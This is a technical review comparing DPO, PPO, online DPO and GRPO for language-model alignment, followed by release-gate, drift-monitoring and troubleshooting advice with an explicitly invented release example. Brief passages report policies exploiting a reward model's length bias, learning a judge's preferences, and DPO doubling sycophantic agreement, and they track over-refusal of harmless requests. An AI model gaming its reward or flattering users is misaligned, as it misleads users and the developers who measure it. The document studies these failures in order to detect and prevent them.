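*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with DPO and with an iterated version of DPO that trains on newly sampled and labelled answers. The experiments used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for programming. The dialogue data included SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and the programming problems came from APPS and CodeContest.

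| Test | Fine-tuned model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, reward model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContest, problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

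On HH, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's lead over iterated DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%.

DPO's safety result depended heavily on the data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but made the answers much less helpful. The improvement is consistent with Razin's finding that training on two answers of the same kind can shift probability to the opposite kind.

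The programming results differ because PPO had no learned reward to overoptimize. Its reward came from running the code on test cases. DPO scored zero on CodeContest and produced meaningless snippets of code after one epoch, which suggests a failed run more than a limit of the method.

PPO's results also depended on tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of the team's improvements, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far below both the fine-tuned model and iterated DPO, so a comparison using this untuned version would have favoured iterated DPO. Normalising the reward signal raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference model raised it to 44.4%.

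Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on five datasets. Each PPO run used a reward model trained on the same pairs as the matching DPO run. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
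| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Its largest leads were in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points), but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety lead came from Chatbot Arena, where the safety score fell from the starting model's 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

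Changing the data made more difference than changing the algorithm. Switching DPO from StackExchange to UltraFeedback added 4.3 points. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback only from 62.2 to 62.8, although accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 53% to 58%. With longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores continued to improve while GSM8K and IFEval scores declined, so for PPO too, the apparent peak depends on the test.

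### How the same comparisons can produce a better policy

A reward model cannot add information to the comparisons it learns from, and it can lose some. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that direct training and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if their policies and reward models can represent the same set of rewards. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the model being trained can represent the best policy. The result holds for any amount of data and any coverage, but it assumes perfect optimisation.

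Their experiments nevertheless found a gap between online and offline training. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR and used DPO both online and offline, so the optimiser could not explain the difference. For the online version, they trained a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With the same number of updates, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The team did not compare the policies at equal drift.

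#### Judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to learn to recognise good summaries, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well under that model. Direct training has to find the policy from the comparisons alone, searching among many more candidates. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among sampled summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

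They also tested two tasks on which judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. With two-word summaries, the online round added at most about 1 point. With quality measured by ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with one particular human summary, it added nothing. Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. When answers are only two words long, there are fewer unexpected outputs that training could make more likely. And a reward model without access to the human summary can hardly predict ROUGE-L, so the online policy had little to learn from.

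In the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin and colleagues, a policy trained on comparisons learned to recognise valid routes without learning to write them, which is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation. An explicit reward model may generalise better simply because it depends less on exact wording.

#### When the models cannot represent the answer

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove results for cases where the policy or the reward model is too limited to represent the ideal solution, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

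| True reward within the reward model's reach? | Best policy within the policy's reach? | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Equal if both can represent the same rewards; otherwise it varies |

New samples do not always fix DPO's problems in the second case. In the last case, when both models can represent the same rewards, online DPO can beat the other two methods.

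Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, were consistent with this. RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and online DPO did better when only the last part of the reward model was trained. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the better choice for a developer whose reward model is small or poorly trained.

Reward models have another theoretical advantage when data is limited. Suppose a reward could depend on d features of an answer but depends on only k of them. A reward model can exploit this, so its error shrinks like (k log d)/n with n comparisons. DPO's error shrinks like d/n because DPO has to learn the value of every partial answer, and those values depend on both the reward and the reference model's behavior. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model would need about a fourteenth as many comparisons, ignoring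 constants.

That figure is optimistic. The proof covers two-token answers, and the fast rate needs a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is usually too slow to run. The practical alternative has a proven error bound of √(k log d/n). DPO's lower bound applies only once n reaches roughly d², or a million comparisons here, and by then the practical method's bound is no better than DPO's. In the team's experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, however, explicit reward models did better, especially with fewer comparisons.

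#### A penalty that covers the policy's own answers

Unlike direct alignment, reinforcement learning also applies its KL penalty to the answers that the policy writes. Song and colleagues' coverage theory depends on this difference, and Xu and colleagues illustrate it with an example of eight prompts with eight possible answers each. There, the reward model and DPO both overvalued some answers that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept such answers rare.

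The penalty may also explain why the order of the data mattered in Tang's experiment. IPO's squared loss contains the same squared term that Nguyen and colleagues analysed in DPO, which acts like a KL penalty only on answers from the current policy. Shuffling the online pairs would therefore weaken the penalty. Best-of-2 has no such term, and shuffling hardly affected it. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, importance weights might recover part of the benefit without new samples, though only while the old answers remain reasonably likely.

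Swamy and colleagues doubt that the penalty is the full explanation. HyPO, which adds a penalty to DPO, still fell short of PPO, and Swamy and colleagues used the same form of regularisation in both their online and offline runs. The explanations are compatible, and none of these experiments measures how much each contributes.

### Online DPO as the middle case

Researchers can use online DPO, which keeps the DPO loss but trains on newly sampled pairs, to test whether reinforcement learning's advantage comes from its loss or from its fresh samples.

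Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often DPO gets new samples. Their experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that needs no value network. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A program checked the final answers to maths problems, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the chat responses.

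| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO were about equal in maths, and each scored higher on one of the two chat tests. Offline DPO was well behind on all three. Fresh samples mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. In maths, the samples did not have to be perfectly fresh, and refreshing the sampling model only every 100 updates still gave 58.9%. In chat, that interval meant about three passes through the prompts and made training unstable.

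The gap between offline and online DPO overstates the value of timing alone, because the online methods also received more labels. The chat runs lasted up to 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, or nearly 47 epochs. Offline DPO reused the same labelled answers throughout, while the online methods received newly labelled ones. The team chose each method's best checkpoint on held-out prompts, which limits the damage from overtraining but does not make up for offline DPO having fewer labels. The team also did not match the methods on drift.

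Online DPO can also overoptimize. In chat training, answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length. Training on chat alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0% while chat scores rose. Training on chat and maths together raised MATH-500 accuracy to 57.3% and kept the chat gains. In maths training, some runs collapsed into very short answers when the reference model stayed fixed. Adding a supervised loss did not help, probably because the preferred answers were losing little probability without it.

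Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, shows how much such results depend on the task. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems with shared code and data. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO reached 58.0%, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning. On the harder MATH problems, these three models and two others scored within 0.54 points of each other, and GRPO came fourth. Two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K, both below DPO.

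Li used one learning rate and β = 0.1 for DPO, so a proper sweep might have narrowed the gap. Changing the loss probably would not have narrowed it, since none of 19 variants was significantly better than ordinary DPO over five seeds each. Li ran no reinforcement learning above 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, DPO reached 83.9% on GSM8K and supervised fine-tuning reached 76.4%. Their order was reversed at the smaller size, so the small-model ranking is a poor guide to larger models.

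### What should decide the choice

The quality of the labels for new answers matters most. When a program can check the answers, as in maths and code, online sampling gives the policy accurate feedback on any answer it generates, and the evidence for online training is strongest. Online DPO is a reasonable first choice in these cases. It matched GRPO in Lanchantin's maths test and needs only two answers per prompt in each training step.

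When the labels have to come from a learned reward model, developers should test that model before building an online pipeline around it. They can collect human ratings on a few hundred pairs of the policy's own answers and check whether the reward model predicts those ratings more accurately than the implicit reward does. If it is clearly more accurate, online training can benefit from that extra accuracy. Otherwise, offline DPO on pairs that include the starting model's own answers avoids the expense of online training, and a better dataset is likely to help more than a new algorithm.

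Limited compute can decide the choice in favor of direct alignment. Li used one GPU for each offline run and two for each reinforcement learning run. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) used one H100 for DPO and four for GRPO. Three epochs of DPO took about 33 hours. Sampling is especially demanding for agents, because each answer may involve a long series of searches and tool calls. *OffSeeker* (2026) chose offline DPO for its research agent for this reason. It sampled several attempts at each task from its own fine-tuned model, had a strong language model score them, and paired the two best with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs.

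A team can increase sampling in steps. After a proper sweep of offline DPO, it can take the best setting and refresh the pairs once, with the same labeller and the original reference model. If the refreshed run beats the offline run at equal drift by more than the measurement error, more frequent refreshes are worth trying. PPO or GRPO makes sense when frequent refreshes still leave a gap that matters to users and the team has time to tune the new method as carefully as it tuned DPO.

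## Guarding a production pipeline against degradation

Several recent models went through both direct alignment and reinforcement learning. Their developers have published many of their settings and safeguards, along with a few failures they caught before release.

### Recipes of released models

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the DPO stages used β = 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and mostly the newest preference data, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. The team dropped pairs in which annotators saw little difference between the answers. They also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute and gave better results, especially in following precise instructions.

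Meta left formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss because including them could make the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The team hypothesized that this happens because these tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so the loss tries to make them more and less likely at the same time. Meta also added a supervised loss on the preferred answers, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep those answers from becoming less likely.

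The Allen Institute for AI placed DPO, with a length-normalised loss, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in two model families, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Early tests for *Tulu 3* (2024) show that DPO can easily make a model worse. The fine-tuned model averaged 55.7 on the team's benchmarks. After DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 5, it averaged 57.3 with one epoch but 53.4 with three. Three epochs at β = 2 gave 46.8. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth brought the three-epoch average at β = 5 up to 56.1.

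The Tülu team also made more pairs from the same prompts, going from 64,000 to 383,000. This left the average about the same, whereas adding new prompts helped.

*Olmo 3* (2025) tuned the amount of preference data. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The team therefore swept the learning rate and dataset size together, and chose among the best checkpoints partly by reading their answers, which they call a "vibe test".

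*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open Swiss family of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that applies direct alignment after reinforcement learning. The 8B model went straight from reinforcement learning to online DPO, in which a judge model picks the best and worst of several fresh answers. On the 70B model this produced short, brittle answers, so the team ran offline DPO first. Across the whole preference stage, the share of degenerate outputs fell from 1.7% to 0.6% for the 8B model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the 70B model.

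| Model and stage | Pairs or prompts | β | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, offline | 271,000 | 5, length-normalised | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Tülu 3 70B, offline | 334,000 | 5, length-normalised | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Olmo 3, offline | up to 200,000 (Think) or 260,000 (Instruct) | 5, length-normalised | chosen by sweep | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, offline | 246,000 | 25, length-normalised | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
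| Apertus 1.5 8B, online | 243,000 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, online | 243,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

For 200-token answers, the length-normalised values of 5 and 25 correspond to 0.025 and 0.125 in ordinary DPO. All these stages lasted one epoch, which is consistent with the evidence against longer runs.

Mistral AI also uses online DPO. In *Ministral 3* (2026), online DPO follows supervised fine-tuning in the instruct models and GRPO in the reasoning models. The policy generates two answers, and a reward model estimates the probability that each is better. The loss uses these probabilities instead of a hard label. Any answer that loops endlessly loses automatically. The team reports that online training clearly improved on offline DPO and was particularly useful against endless answers.

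### Where reinforcement learning has taken over

Reinforcement learning now produces much of the improvement on tasks with checkable answers. In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 8.2% to 23.3% with DPO and then to 57.9% with reinforcement learning. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes pipelines built mainly on reinforcement learning and distillation. One trains the model on a sequence of subjects, and another trains several specialist models and then combines their skills in a single student model.

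Lambert notes that developers often drop the KL penalty when a program checks the answers, because the reward is then much closer to what they want. Training can still have side effects. When the Olmo team trained only on precise instructions, chat scores fell as instruction scores rose. Mixing in other tasks prevented the fall in chat scores.

DPO can still be useful preparation for reinforcement learning. In a test on Olmo 3 7B, the benchmark average was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 71.9 after adding reinforcement learning, and 74.1 with DPO between the two. On two of the ten tests, ZebraLogic and IFEval, scores after reinforcement learning were higher without DPO, by half a point or less. These figures come from single evaluation runs.

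### Defaults in hosted services

The best β values in the sweeps described earlier ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, and hosted fine-tuning services mostly recommend larger ones. Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* gives a default of 0.1 and a useful range of 0.05 to 0.9. Microsoft gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.5. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* suggests starting at 0.1, with a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and warns that the preference data should resemble what the starting model already writes. These recommendations are cautious, so a team training on general chat data may want to test smaller β values too.

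Together AI's option to divide the log-ratios by answer length, which is off by default, needs particular care. If a developer turns it on and leaves β at 0.1, a 200-token answer gets the equivalent of β = 0.0005 in ordinary DPO, a fiftieth of the Tülu setting. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO, which also divides by length, collapsed when trained for three epochs at β = 0.1.

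Together AI can also stop a run when the validation loss levels off. Stopping early saves compute but does not replace judging answers from several checkpoints. The service also reports the KL divergence.

According to OpenAI's guide to DPO, developers can set β between 0 and 2 or keep the default, which lets the platform choose. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. In the guide, OpenAI also tells developers to run their own evaluations. OpenAI is now closing the service. According to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models.

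### Before training

A team should decide how it will evaluate a new run before seeing any of the run's results. The evaluation needs two sets of prompts, one for choosing settings and checkpoints and another for the release decision. The judge model, its instructions, the sampling settings and the comparison answers must also stay fixed. The Apertus team kept some benchmarks out of development to check whether its recipe had become too specialised to the others.

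Training data should not contain the test questions. The Olmo 3 team searched for shared eight-token sequences and removed training examples that matched at least half of a test item. Teams should also store their own copies of evaluation sets, because hosted platforms can close. OpenAI, for example, gave less than six months' notice on its *Deprecations* page that its evaluation platform would shut down on November 30, 2026.

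Next, the team should look for superficial differences between preferred and rejected answers. A quick test is to train a simple classifier only on features such as length, headings, lists and emojis. If it can pick out the preferred answers, the policy can learn the same shortcut. The test matters most when one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, because any difference in style between the two models then affects the whole dataset. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), five datasets built from such model pairs raised a small Qwen model's average benchmark score by a mean of only 0.55 points, compared with 3.18 for an existing preference mixture.

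Length is usually the easiest shortcut to find. In the unfiltered Olmo data, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of the pairs. The Olmo team limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered benchmark scores somewhat after DPO, but reinforcement learning was then more stable and produced a better model.

Corrections for length can also go too far. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested the length penalty of Park and colleagues on human preference data. The penalty removed 77% to 89% of the extra length that DPO had added, but the policy then preferred the shorter answer on the affected pairs. Computing the classifier's features on the policy's own answers is a useful check for a reversed bias after any correction.

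Reading a few hundred complete training examples, exactly as the model will receive them, reveals faults that don't show up in statistics. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a bug had removed custom system prompts from the training data for SmolLM3, a small Hugging Face model, and its developers found this by chatting with the model, not from their standard metrics.

The team can then run the small sweep described earlier, with several checkpoints per epoch, and add dataset size as a third setting if the budget allows. Some developers also repeat the best setting with several seeds. Geng and colleagues tried five and kept the best run, following the Tülu team's practice. The team then needs to confirm that run's score on the release set.

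### Release gates

A release gate is a requirement that a candidate model must meet before it reaches users. Gates have to test abilities separately because an average score can hide a loss in one of them. The table shows some of the scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct after each training stage.

| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBenchHard, reasoning | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
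| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO brought large gains in reasoning and chat, but the safety score fell by 3.2 points and later training recovered little of that. The small drop on IFEval is within the noise, since the team measured a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated evaluations.

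Some side effects of DPO need separate tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users, and that reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training only on pairs chosen by a GPT judge produced less sycophancy than training only on pairs that always preferred the larger model's answer. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traced a bias towards harmless options to the DPO stage of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct. Olmo 3 32B Think, whose DPO stage compared reasoning instead of chat answers, did not acquire this bias. The content of the pairs mattered in both cases, so a new data source is a reason to repeat the full set of tests even if the loss and settings stay the same.

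At a minimum, the gates should cover:

- quality, as a length-controlled win rate against the model now in use
- drift from the first model, average length, and the share of answers that loop or stop early
- refusals of unsafe requests and of harmless ones
- factual accuracy, mathematics, code and any task that matters to users but is missing from the preference data.

The drift gate should be less strict than the others because a large change may be an improvement. Exceeding its limit can trigger a wider review instead of automatic rejection. Noise can also cause false alarms. If each of ten independent gates has a 5% chance of failing a sound model, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. When a model narrowly fails a gate, the team should therefore retest it on reserve prompts, under a rule written in advance.

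The previous release has to remain ready to use, together with its tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and sampling settings. Apertus shows why these should be kept with the weights. Its developers planned a final training stage after DPO, but this stage hurt the 70B model's performance in mathematics, so they released the DPO checkpoint. They later found that the two stages had used inconsistent tokenizer configurations. Once this was corrected, the final stage was stable and produced modest gains. Releasing the earlier checkpoint was the right decision even though the team had not yet found the cause.

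A team can release the new model to a small share of traffic first. If it has permission to sample conversations, it can compare the old and new models on the same requests, without telling the judge which model wrote which answer, and track length, loops and refusals. Rare failures take large samples to find. If 3,000 random answers contain no loops, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean hundreds of loops a day in a busy product. The team should add new kinds of failure to the evaluation set for the next release.

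### Drift over repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds. For example, *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes running offline DPO and then two rounds on new pairs, each time sampling 16 answers per prompt and using a reward model to form the pair. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, the logged drift restarts from zero.

Let π₀ be the first model, and π₁ and π₂ the policies after one and two rounds. Adding the log-ratios and averaging over answers from π₂ gives

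KL(π₂, π₀) = KL(π₂, π₁) + E₂[log(π₁/π₀)].

The last term is like the first round's drift, but averaged over the second policy's answers. If the second round further raises the probability of answers that the first round made much more likely, this term is larger than the first round's drift, and the total exceeds the sum of the two logged figures.

We can roughly estimate the effect by treating the square root of the drift as a distance, as before. Suppose each of five rounds has a measured drift of 4 nats, a distance of 2. If the rounds change unrelated things, the squared distances add up to 20 nats. If they all push in the same direction, such as towards longer answers, the distances add up to 10 and the total drift is 100 nats. A limit of 10 nats per round would not trigger an alarm in either case.

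Each round therefore needs two measurements on the same prompts, one from the round's reference model and one from the first model. Length, refusals and factual accuracy also need both comparisons, because a loss of 1 point per round can pass every gate and still add up to 5 points over five rounds. Keeping the original reference model, as Kim and colleagues advise, limits this accumulation directly. A team that resets it should at least give the gates fixed minimum values as well as limits on the change since the last release.

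### Symptoms and first responses

Going back to an earlier checkpoint is a reasonable immediate response to almost every symptom below. The last column lists what to try next.

| Symptom | Likely causes | First responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers keep getting longer | Preferred answers are longer; the judge favours length | Limit the length gap in the pairs; add a length penalty and check that it does not reverse the bias |
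| Repetition or endless answers | Probability has concentrated on a few phrases; end markers are in the loss or missing from the data | Leave formatting tokens out of the loss; look for truncated answers; label loops as rejected in new pairs |
| Very short or abrupt answers | End markers are in the loss; online training started from an unstable model | Leave formatting tokens out of the loss; run an offline stage first |
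| Fewer refusals of unsafe requests | Both answers in many safety pairs are refusals | Remove pairs with very similar answers; add a supervised loss on good refusals |
| More refusals of harmless requests | Safety data contain few harmless requests that look dangerous | Add such requests, with helpful answers preferred |
| More agreement with mistaken users | The source of the pairs rewards agreement | Train on each data source separately and compare |
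| Lower scores on tasks outside the data | Too much drift; a fault in the configuration | Compare tokenizers and templates; lower the learning rate; add pairs for those tasks |
| The judge's scores rise but people disagree | The policy has learned the judge's preferences | Collect new human ratings; change the judge |

When scores fall, it makes sense to rule out a configuration fault first, because checking for one takes much less work than retraining. The Apertus tokenizer is one example, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides another. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts and has mechanisms that spread the load among them. DPO converged normally but made the model less accurate, although the same recipe worked on an ordinary model. The developers suspected that the balancing mechanisms were too strong for DPO's low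 learning rate. After they switched the mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

### A release decision

All the figures in this example are invented. A company runs an assistant based on an 8-billion-parameter model that has already had one round of DPO. It runs a second round on new preference pairs, using the current release as the reference model. Before training, it sets the requirements in the second column, including a drift limit based on where quality began to fall in earlier runs. The release set has 4,000 general prompts and 2,000 unsafe ones.

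| Measure | Requirement | Current release | End of epoch | 40% of epoch | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate against current release | at least 52% | – | 54.1% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Drift from current release (nats) | none | 0 | 14 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Drift from first model (nats) | review above 40 | 18 | 55 | 34 | 33 |
| Tokens per answer | at most 330 | 300 | 372 | 322 | 311 |
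| Looping answers | at most 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe requests refused | at least 96% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| Harmless requests refused | at most 4% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Factual questions correct | at least 61% | 62.0% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Code problems solved | at least 54% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 55.3% | 55.1% |

The final checkpoint has the best win rate but fails most of the other gates. It has drifted only 14 nats from the current release but 55 from the first model. That is well over the sum of 14 and the current release's own drift of 18 from the first model, so the second round has largely continued in the direction of the first.

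The checkpoint at 40% of the epoch fails only the test on unsafe requests. The shortfall of 1.9 points is more than three times the standard error of about 0.5, so a second test is unlikely to change the result. The company keeps the current release in use and reads the 118 unsafe requests that this checkpoint did not refuse. It then finds that both answers are refusals in 70% of the safety pairs, removes those pairs, and retrains from the current release.

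The best checkpoint of the new run passes every gate. Because the company has used the release set to reject two candidates and guide the repair, it repeats the main tests on reserve prompts. The win rate is 53.1% and the model refuses 96.5% of unsafe requests, so the company accepts it for a trial on 5% of traffic.

After a week, the company compares 3,000 live answers from each model. The new model loops in 27 of them, or 0.9%, and the old one in 3. Nearly all the loops come late in long conversations, which the release set hardly covered. The new model's rate is three times the limit, so the company sends all traffic back to the old model the same day.

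The data preparation software had caused the problem by cutting long conversations at 2,048 tokens, which left many preferred answers without an end marker. The company removes the truncated pairs, adds 500 long conversations to the release set and trains again. The next candidate passes the old gates, loops in 1 of the 500 conversations and shows no increase in loops during a second trial. The company releases it to everyone and keeps the previous version available.
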